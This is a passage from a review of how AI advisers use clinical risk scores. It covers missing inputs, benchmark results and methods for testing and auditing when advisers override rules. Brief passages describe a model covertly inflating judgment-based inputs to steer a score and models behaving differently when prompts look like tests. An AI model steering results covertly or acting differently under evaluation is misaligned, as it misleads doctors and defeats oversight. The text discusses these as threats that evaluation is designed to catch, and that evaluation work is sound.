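| Model extracts using retrieved literature, code calculates | 0.39 | 1.85 |
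| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Treating doctors | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Both designs that used code calculated the final scores the same way, so the large gap between them must come from extraction. HAS-BLED gives a point for hypertension only if systolic blood pressure is above 160. Models often gave the point to anyone diagnosed with hypertension, even when treatment had controlled it. The expert definitions corrected such mistakes, but someone had to write one for every item.

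When the models worked alone, the accuracy of their arithmetic depended on the formula. For the stroke score, which adds up whole points, their totals matched the items they had listed more than 97 percent of the time. For EuroSCORE II, a more complicated equation, five of the six models produced results that matched their listed items for at most 16 percent of patients.

By contrast, *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports that language models calculated EuroSCORE II with lower average error than an algorithmic approach. In Berlin too, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than the other models at calculating this score. But many of Gemini's results did not follow from the items it had listed, so a doctor could not have checked how it reached them.

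The treating doctors tended to underestimate risk, perhaps because they reused old scores or forgot some definitions. But they worked under time pressure, while the specialists had a form that defined each item. The study compares the system with routine practice at one hospital, and careful doctors with the same form might have done much better. The specialists also assumed that missing laboratory values were normal, which can put a patient in the wrong category.

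### Missing facts

If a note doesn't mention diabetes, the patient may not have it, or nobody may have asked. Sometimes the missing information doesn't change the risk category. CHADS2, an older stroke score, gives two points for a previous stroke and one for each of four other risk factors. Two points count as high risk, so a patient who has had a stroke is at high risk whatever else is missing from the note.

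In general, let $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest totals that the missing facts still allow, and let $T$ be the threshold. The answer is settled if $S_{\min} \ge T$ or $S_{\max} < T$, and open if $S_{\min} < T \le S_{\max}$.

In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight language models could tell when the available information was enough to settle the answer. They wrote 94 cases for 16 scores and tested each model only on scores it could explain correctly. The models made almost no mistakes with complete information. With incomplete information, they often gave an answer when they should have said "unable to determine", and sometimes said "unable to determine" when the answer was already settled.

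The table shows the share of correct responses for five of the models under two prompts. One asked the model to think step by step. The other added a plea to answer only if it was certain, since the user would supposedly be fined and imprisoned for the model's mistakes.

| Model | Settled cases, step by step | Settled cases, with plea | Open cases, step by step | Open cases, with plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
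| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 85% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 93% | 60% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 73% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 89% | 36% | 43% |

The plea usually made models more cautious in general, which helped with open cases but often hurt with settled ones. Watanabe and colleagues classified 125 errors and found that 102 (82 percent) came from filling in a missing fact with a plausible value. Each model faced only about 30 cases of each kind, so small differences between models mean little. But the general failure is clear, and a few lines of code can avoid it by computing both totals.

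### Asking only the questions that matter

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, developed this idea into a complete procedure. A language model reads the note and marks each input as present, absent or unknown. The model must copy the words that support each fact it reports, and a program changes the input to "unknown" if those words are not in the note. The program also converts the units and works out which scores are still possible. If they all fall in one category, the program reports that category. Otherwise it asks about an unknown input, but only if the answer could change the category.

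Suppose a patient's documented HEART inputs add up to 2 points and the only unknown input is troponin, which is worth 0 to 2 points. The total could be anywhere from 2 to 4, which spans low risk (0 to 3) and moderate risk (4 to 6), so the program prompts for the troponin result. If the documented inputs added up to 0, the total would be at most 2. The patient would be low risk whatever the troponin result, so the program wouldn't prompt for it.

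When several items are missing, the answer to one can make others unnecessary. If the electrocardiogram is also missing, the patient with two points could have a final score from 2 to 6. An electrocardiogram worth 2 points would narrow the range to 4 to 6, which means moderate risk whatever the troponin result, though the doctor might still want the troponin test for other reasons. A normal electrocardiogram would leave the range at 2 to 4, and the program would still need the troponin result to determine the category.

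Vera Zúñiga compared this procedure with three others on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of six calculators. One alternative asked about every missing input. Another treated missing inputs as normal, as MedCalc-Bench does. In these procedures, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts. In the third alternative, the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 worked as an agent that read the note, asked questions, ran the calculator and decided when to answer. A simulated clinician answered the questions, either perfectly or with some mistakes and gaps.

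| | Ask only what matters | Ask about everything missing | Treat missing as normal | Claude Opus 5.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect clinician** | | | | |
| Correct category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Questions per case | 0.92 | 1.78 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Questions that could not matter | 0% | 48.1% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Answered too early | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0.2% |
| Patients placed too low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
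| **Unreliable clinician** | | | | |
| Correct category | 87.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.5% |
| Answered too early | 0% | 0% | 38.7% | 2.7% |
| Patients placed too low | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 0.5% |

Treating missing facts as normal put 8.5 percent of patients in too low a risk category, even when the clinician could have answered every question correctly. That figure depends on how complete the notes are. In separate runs with perfect extraction, the same assumption led to the right category in 96 percent of cases when a tenth of the inputs were missing and 82 percent when half were missing.

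With an unreliable clinician, treating missing facts as normal seems most accurate because the test counts "unable to determine" as wrong, and a system that rarely asks questions rarely has to give that answer. But when this system did give a category, it was right only about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for the two procedures that asked about missing facts.

The Opus 5.5 agent did very well with a perfect clinician. On messy notes full of typos and abbreviations, it was right in 99.8 percent of cases, compared with 98.6 percent for the rule-based procedure. The difference may come from Haiku's weaker reading, because the same procedure reached 99.5 percent on messy notes with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that runs on a laptop. Qwen missed 17 percent of the findings that a note explicitly ruled out, but it marked them as unknown, so the program asked about them when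 they mattered.

A language model wrote all the notes in this experiment, and real notes are usually less complete. Vera Zúñiga therefore also tried 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench. Only 52 percent contained enough information to determine the category, ranging from 13 percent for HEART to 90 percent for PERC. Treating missing inputs as normal matched the benchmark's category for 69 percent of the reports. That agreement is weak evidence for the convention, because the benchmark's answers follow it too, so most of the mismatches probably come from extraction errors or faulty answers.

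If nobody can supply a decisive fact, the program can assign the patient to the highest risk category that the known facts allow. With the unreliable clinician, this put about 10 to 13 percent of patients in too high a category. Overestimating risk is usually safer than underestimating it, but some of those patients would stay in the hospital unnecessarily.

The language model can still influence the result through inputs that require judgment. A model biased toward admission could rate the patient's account of the pain "highly suspicious" and raise the HEART score enough to support it, without openly overriding the formula. To make this harder, the system can collect the ratings before it calculates anything and keep the user's preferred answer out of the extraction prompt. The supporting quotations also let a doctor challenge a rating.

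### Drafting a rule where none exists

Sometimes the right rule exists only in a journal article. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 turn article abstracts into 2,164 working calculators, few of which seem to be available online. In a manual check of 100, the calculation logic was correct in about 88 percent of ratings, so these calculators need review before use.

When there is no published rule, a language model can help write one. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a system that produces short checklists with one point per item. A model proposes items from summary statistics and a description of the data, without seeing any patient's record. A program tests each item against recorded outcomes and discards those that predict poorly or largely duplicate another item. A second model removes items that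 make no medical sense, and a third assembles a checklist, which it revises according to how well each version predicts. The program then sets the cut-off.

One of the resulting checklists predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis, using a breathing test that compares lung function with the normal value:

- Lung function has fallen by at least 15 percent from its best in five years.
- Lung function is at or below 50 percent of normal.
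- Lung function is at or below 30 percent of normal.
- The patient has had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in the hospital or 20 days at home.

Two points mean high risk. Anyone whose lung function is at or below 30 percent of normal automatically meets two of the criteria, so the checklist gives severe loss double weight without requiring any multiplication.

Across eight hospital prediction tasks, the checklists had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression with fitted weights. When a language model wrote the checklists without testing them on data, the average was only 0.59. In these tasks, the model's knowledge was of little use until a program had checked its proposals against outcomes, although Dawes's work on equal weights had suggested that a model with broad knowledge might be able to choose good variables and signs by itself.

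The checklists also ranked patients better than established guidelines in two tests on new populations. One test used a cystic fibrosis checklist built with British data and tested on Canadian data. But an AUROC of 0.71 is modest, and another method produced a better score in five of the eight hospital tasks. The system also needs a database of outcomes, so an adviser cannot validate a new checklist during a conversation. The adviser should present an untested checklist as a list of things to consider, without giving a probability for the total.

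### Wording the result

The adviser should give the rule's output first, with the version of the rule and the points for each input, so that the user can correct a mistake. It should then say where the probability comes from and which people it describes. For the 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure and a HEART score of 3, it might write:

> Her HEART score is 3 out of 10, which means low risk. She has one point for her account of the pain, one for her age and one for having two risk factors. In a Dutch study of 2,388 emergency patients with chest pain, 1.7 percent of those with 0 to 3 points had a major cardiac event within six weeks. The usual recommendation is to send her home.

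If the patient differs from the people in that study, or the rule is old, the adviser should add that here.

A departure from the rule belongs in a separate statement, with the fact behind it and what anyone knows about that fact's predictive value. Suppose a second troponin test comes back high:

> I recommend keeping her in the hospital, although her score alone would allow discharge. The score uses her first troponin test, which was normal, but a second test three hours later was four times the limit. I have no record of how often exceptions like this one turn out to be right.

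The adviser should not raise the 1.7 percent based on its own judgment and present the new figure as the HEART result. A doctor who saw only the new figure could not tell how much of it came from the Dutch patient data and how much from the adviser.

The adviser should also say when the score remains uncertain. If the note does not say whether heart disease runs in this woman's family, and she doesn't know, her score could be either 3 or 4. The adviser should report both scores and the recommendation for each, and say which recommendation it is giving in the meantime.

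## How to test an adviser's deference

Giving an AI adviser cases for which the right response is already clear is a better way to predict what it will do than asking whether it trusts formulas. When asked, the models of 2024 rated experts above algorithms, but they then bet on the algorithms. Anyone with a published score can run this test using invented cases. Testing whether the adviser's overrides make predictions more accurate is harder because it requires real cases with known outcomes.

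### Five versions of one case

The test starts with an ordinary case and changes one thing at a time. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used this design in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* to study the urgency of care that OpenAI's health chatbot recommended. They wrote 60 cases and tested each in 16 versions. Each case served as its own control, so a consistent difference between two versions must have come from what the researchers changed.

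For the HEART score, the base case can be the 58-year-old smoker with chest pain, high blood pressure and a total of 3 points. The user asks whether she can go home. The prompt includes the scoring rules, so the test doesn't measure whether the adviser remembers them.

| Version | Change to the file | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applies | None | Report 3 points and recommend sending her home |
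| Uninformative detail | Her neighbor died of a heart attack last week | The same |
| Decisive fact | A second troponin test, three hours later, is four times the limit | Report 3 points, but recommend keeping her in the hospital because of the second test |
| Missing input | The file no longer contains the first troponin result | Ask for it, or explain that her total could be 3 to 5 and her risk low or moderate |
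| Outside the population | She has no chest pain, and a surgeon wants to know her risk of a heart attack during a knee operation | Explain that the score is for emergency patients with chest pain, and look for another rule |

The tester has to choose the uninformative detail carefully. A neighbor's heart attack would work, but a brother's would count as family history and raise this patient's score to 4. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes a prompt for generating such details with a language model. The prompt calls for one casual sentence that does not directly involve the patient, and one of its examples is that the patient's dog has diabetes.

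In this example, the neighbor's death and the second troponin test both make admission seem more attractive, so an adviser that admitted everyone would get the decisive fact right for the wrong reason. Other base cases should include a decisive fact that lowers the risk, such as a parolee whose score predicts a violation but who is in the last weeks of a terminal illness. Some files should also lack an input that cannot change the risk category, to catch advisers that ask for every missing input.

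The test should also include borderline cases. In some versions of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, family or friends played down the patient's symptoms. When two levels of urgency were both reasonable, these remarks raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. They had no significant effect on cases with a single right answer, so a test with only clear cases would have missed the problem.

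Two people who know the rule should write down the right responses before anyone runs the test, and a third should check that the versions differ only as intended. It is easy to introduce other differences by accident. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked a language model to rewrite 60 cases in patients' everyday language without changing any facts. A physician reviewed the rewrites and found that eight had changed the content or the urgency.

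### Two error rates

The results should include two error rates. The unwarranted override rate is the share of cases in which the adviser departs from the rule even though the rule applies and nothing in the file justifies an exception. The missed exception rate is the share of cases with a fact that does justify an exception in which the adviser still gives the rule's recommendation. Responses to missing inputs and to people outside the rule's population need separate counts, because in those cases the adviser should not simply follow or reject the rule.

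With 50 base cases, there are 100 files in which the rule should stand (50 ordinary ones and 50 with an uninformative detail) and 50 with a decisive fact. Three invented advisers might do as follows:

| Adviser | Follows the rule, all 150 files | Unwarranted overrides | Missed exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Usually recognizes exceptions | 67% | 5% | 10% |
| Overrides a third of files at random | 67% | 33% | 66% |

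If a test measured only how often each adviser followed the rule, the first adviser would get a perfect score despite missing every exception, and the other two would get equal scores.

The second adviser looks good in the test but could still do worse than the rule in practice, because decisive facts are much rarer in real files. The earlier example of false exceptions shows the same problem.

Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty about how often an adviser errs. An adviser that wrongly overrides the rule 6 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of making no such mistake with 50 patients. Asking about the same 50 patients again shows how consistent the adviser is but doesn't enlarge the sample.

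*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the largest matched test of missed exceptions, contains 5,383 pairs of diagnostic cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair is the same as the first, except that the key evidence is replaced so that a different disease becomes the right diagnosis. The "bias trap rate" is the share of pairs in which a model that got the first case right gave the same diagnosis for the second. It was 52 percent for GPT-5, 61 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

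GPT-5 got the first case right in about 54 of every 100 pairs. In the second case of those 54 pairs, it kept the old diagnosis in 28, switched to the right one in 16 and chose a third disease in 10. Physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96 percent sound, so faulty cases can explain only a small share of the errors. But the test required models to depart from their own first impression, and they might treat a published rule differently.

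Triage studies already report errors in both directions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7 percent of its responses and too much in 5.3 percent. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3 and 7.3 percent. In the high-risk cases, Grok recommended too little urgency 22 percent of the time, a rate that can't be seen in an overall accuracy figure.

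### Scoring the answers

The answer format can affect the result as much as the case does. Ramaswamy and colleagues had ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department. It chose too low a level of care in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models on an asthma emergency case of their own, changing only the answer format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose D in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times with letters and 25 times in its own words, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

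However, free text is not always better. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original emergencies on six models, the answers were not urgent enough 17 percent of the time with the original prompt and 50 percent of the time with free text. All the free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as the level below D. Many free-text answers also made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check first. A test that allows only one message cannot show what the model would have said after the patient replied.

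A test of deference works best when the adviser can answer freely and ask questions, and when the tester supplies the missing input if the adviser asks for it. The grader then records the score the adviser reported and the action it recommended, and gives no credit for a warning buried in the last paragraph. Running a sample of the cases with fixed answer choices would show how much the format affects the results.

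### An audit with real outcomes

Invented cases show whether an adviser recognizes an exception that the test's designer had in mind. Real files contain facts whose importance nobody knows in advance. An audit uses past cases with known outcomes and compares three sets of predictions:

- the rule's predictions,
- the adviser's own predictions from the file, without the rule's output,
- the adviser's final predictions after it has seen the rule's output.

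Comparing the first set with the third shows whether the overrides helped. The second set is necessary for telling deference apart from simple agreement.

Suppose the audit covers 2,000 cases and the adviser overrides the rule in 100 of them. The rule is right in 60 of those cases and the adviser in 40. The adviser therefore makes 20 fewer correct predictions than the rule, so its accuracy across the whole audit is one percentage point lower.

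The uncertainty depends on the 100 overrides, not the 2,000 cases. An approximate 95 percent interval for the share in which the rule was right is

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.50 \text{ to } 0.70$$

At 50 percent the overrides would make no difference, and at 70 percent they would lower accuracy by two points. So the audit gives fairly good evidence that the overrides don't help, but only a rough estimate of the harm. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take nearly 400 overrides, which at the same override rate would require more than 7,000 cases.

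Dividing the overrides by reason increases the uncertainty. If 20 of them relied on a promised job and the rule was right in 12 of those, its true accuracy in such cases could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. The auditor should choose a few categories of reasons beforehand, because searching through many afterward will probably turn up one that looks good by chance.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, according to *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A language model that sees a rule's prediction as well as its own could also do worse than the better of the two alone.

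### Testing for information the rule lacks

Suppose the rule in this audit is right in 80 percent of all cases. It was right in only 60 percent of the cases the adviser overrode, so the adviser seems to have noticed something the rule misses. But it may just have overridden borderline scores, for which the rule is often wrong anyway. Separating these explanations requires comparing people whose inputs to the rule are the same.

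Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test for this. Let $X$ be the rule's inputs, $\hat{Y}$ the judge's prediction and $Y$ the outcome. If the judge adds nothing to the inputs, then

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

The hypothesis being tested is that, among people with the same inputs, the judge's prediction is unrelated to the outcome. The test pairs people who have identical inputs, then swaps the judge's predictions within randomly chosen pairs. If the judge knows nothing more than the inputs, the swaps should be as likely to reduce the number of errors as to increase it. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone would do as well as the judge did.

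Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which has nine inputs, to judge whether such patients need to stay in the hospital. If each admission is counted as a prediction of a bad outcome, the doctors were right for 55 percent of the patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60 percent and would have missed only slightly more of the patients who needed care.

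The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, most swaps made no difference because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. Of the 44 swaps that mattered, 42 would have added errors and 2 would have removed them. By chance, that is about as likely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

The doctors therefore appear to have known something useful that the score omitted, even though they were less accurate than the score. For example, they may have known whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score does not include. But admitting a patient can also affect the outcome. A patient already in the hospital may be more likely to receive an urgent procedure, which counted as a bad outcome, so admissions could look wiser than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that their setting reduced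 this problem, because a specialist usually made the later decision about the procedure and the records showed whether discharged patients returned.

The same test works for an AI adviser if the test uses its predictions from the full files in place of the doctors' decisions. As with the doctors, passing would justify looking for the missing fact and adding it to the rule, but not letting the adviser override the rule. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a language model trained to point out such unused information in text.

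When a rule has dozens of inputs, few people match exactly on all of them. For such rules, Alur and colleagues instead suggest fitting one model to the inputs alone and another to the inputs plus the judge's predictions, then comparing the two on new cases.

### Too many overrides or the wrong ones

An adviser can do badly because it overrides too often or because it overrides in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They studied people who receive an AI's recommendation, but the method also works if the rule takes the AI's place and the adviser takes the person's. The reliance level is then

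$$\gamma = P(\text{final} = \text{rule} \mid \text{adviser's own prediction} \neq \text{rule})$$

Suppose that the adviser's own predictions differ from the rule's in 400 of the 2,000 audited cases, which include all 100 overrides. Someone has sorted these cases by whether the file contains a decisive fact:

| Disagreements | Cases | Rule right | Adviser's own prediction right |
|---|---|---|---|
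| Decisive fact in the file | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| No decisive fact | 340 | 255 | 85 |
| Total | 400 | 267 | 133 |

The adviser's results can then be compared with those of other policies:

| Policy | Overrides | Right in the 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 0 | 267 |
| Override only for decisive facts | 60 | 303 |
| Make 100 overrides, chosen as well as possible | 100 | 283 |
| What the adviser did | 100 | 247 |

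The adviser falls 56 correct predictions short of the best policy. Twenty of these are its reliance loss, because an adviser that overrides the rule 100 times would fall 20 short even if it chose the best cases to override. The other 36 are its discrimination loss, which comes from overriding in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain over always following the better source, which is 36 here. This adviser mainly needs to get better at recognizing exceptions. Until it does, it would make 20 more correct predictions by following the rule every time.

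The distinction changed the interpretation of a real experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

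*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common approach of measuring separately how often people follow good and bad AI outputs. Guo and colleagues object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct. If a rule is right for 98 percent of similar patients, a doctor who follows it has not made a mistake just because one of the other 2 percent has a heart attack. The right standard is the best decision someone could have made with the information available. That standard is hard to estimate when every file is different. The example avoids this difficulty by assuming that someone has already sorted the files correctly.

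The 2025 framework measures how much a new piece of information could improve decisions:

$$\text{added value} = R(\text{rule and new information}) - R(\text{rule})$$

Here $R$ is the average result of using the information in the best possible way. In the example, the adviser's verdict alone adds nothing to accuracy, because the rule is right in 67 percent of the cases where they disagree (assuming this holds whichever outcome the rule predicts), so the best policy ignores the verdict. If the adviser also correctly reports whether the file contains a decisive fact, the best policy makes 36 more correct predictions, a gain of 1.8 percentage points over all 2,000 cases. So an adviser's reasons could be useful even when its verdicts don't improve accuracy.

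Anyone comparing published results should check how the researchers defined reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, found three common ways of thinking about reliance and clear gaps in how researchers measure it.

### What can invalidate the results

**Missing outcomes.** A parole board never learns whether a man it kept in prison would have violated parole. Suppose 30 of the 100 overrides kept men in prison, and the rule was right about 42 of the 70 men who were released. The rule was still right in 60 percent of the cases with known outcomes, but its accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 42 to 72 percent.

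As in the child-welfare records, treatment can also prevent the outcome the rule predicted. An auditor can correct for this by using only untreated people and giving more weight to those whose records resemble those of treated people. If staff investigated 90 percent of a group of families, each family they left alone would count ten times. Zhang and Coston accept this method in their study of risk prediction. They also accept fitting a model to everyone, with treatment as an input, and then setting treatment to zero. Both methods fail if the records are incomplete or if everyone of a certain kind got treatment. Where possible, the adviser's predictions should also be hidden from staff so that the predictions cannot affect the outcomes.

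The model's training data may include the outcomes of the test cases, so the safest audit uses private records of cases whose outcomes occurred after training ended. Models can also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so the audit's prompts should resemble ordinary requests.

An adviser's explanation may have little to do with its answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models proposed answers to problems, some of them wrong. They separately asked each model to judge the proposed answer and to solve the problem. In logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still gave it as their own 93 to 100 percent of the time. An adviser might likewise explain correctly why a rule does not apply and then follow it. The same evidence could also help weaker models and harm stronger ones, so a test of one model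 may not predict how another will treat a rule.

A better check is to remove the stated reason from the file and run the case again. If the adviser still overrides the rule, that reason was not necessary for the override. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes doing this with irrelevant entries. In some hernia cases, deleting notes about the skin moved a model back toward the right diagnosis, because the notes had made skin diseases or allergies seem more likely. An auditor can also test many facts together by varying them across invented files and fitting a statistical model to the advice, as Ross and Lo did with investors.

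*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that language models question a tool's alarms more than its reassurances, so the test should include both false alarms and false reassurances from the rule.

An audit of an adviser may not hold up when the model or the question changes. Companies can update a model without changing its name. When Bo and colleagues repeated their betting experiment with newer models, the earlier bias toward algorithms had almost disappeared. Changing the question also matters. Ren and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained only 19 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC, and the rest was among questions about the same data. An audit of an adviser's predictions of missed court dates is therefore weak evidence about its predictions of new crimes, even for the same defendants.

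### Which parts researchers have run

Researchers have tried most parts of the matched test separately, but they have generally not used the newest models or a published rule that the adviser had to follow or override.

| Part of the test | Closest existing work | Models or people tested |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative detail | Remarks playing down symptoms, in triage | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 |
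| Decisive fact | Matched pairs of diagnoses, without a published rule | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others |
| Missing input | Vera Zúñiga's experiment with six medical calculators | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Outside the population | Physicians' review of which patients qualified for a calculator | A system based on GPT-4 |
| Audit of rule, adviser, and adviser shown the rule | Bail judges who saw a risk score | Human judges only |
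| Test for added information | Admissions for bleeding | Emergency doctors only |
| Reliance and discrimination loss | Three experiments with AI recommendations | People only |

The missing-input test is the most up to date, and the largest gap is the outcome audit.

A hospital could run the matched test on a new model in an afternoon, since 50 base cases in five versions take only 250 conversations. The audit takes longer, but a hospital that already records HEART scores and six-week outcomes has much of the necessary data. It would still need the notes as they stood when the doctor decided, because later entries could reveal the outcome.
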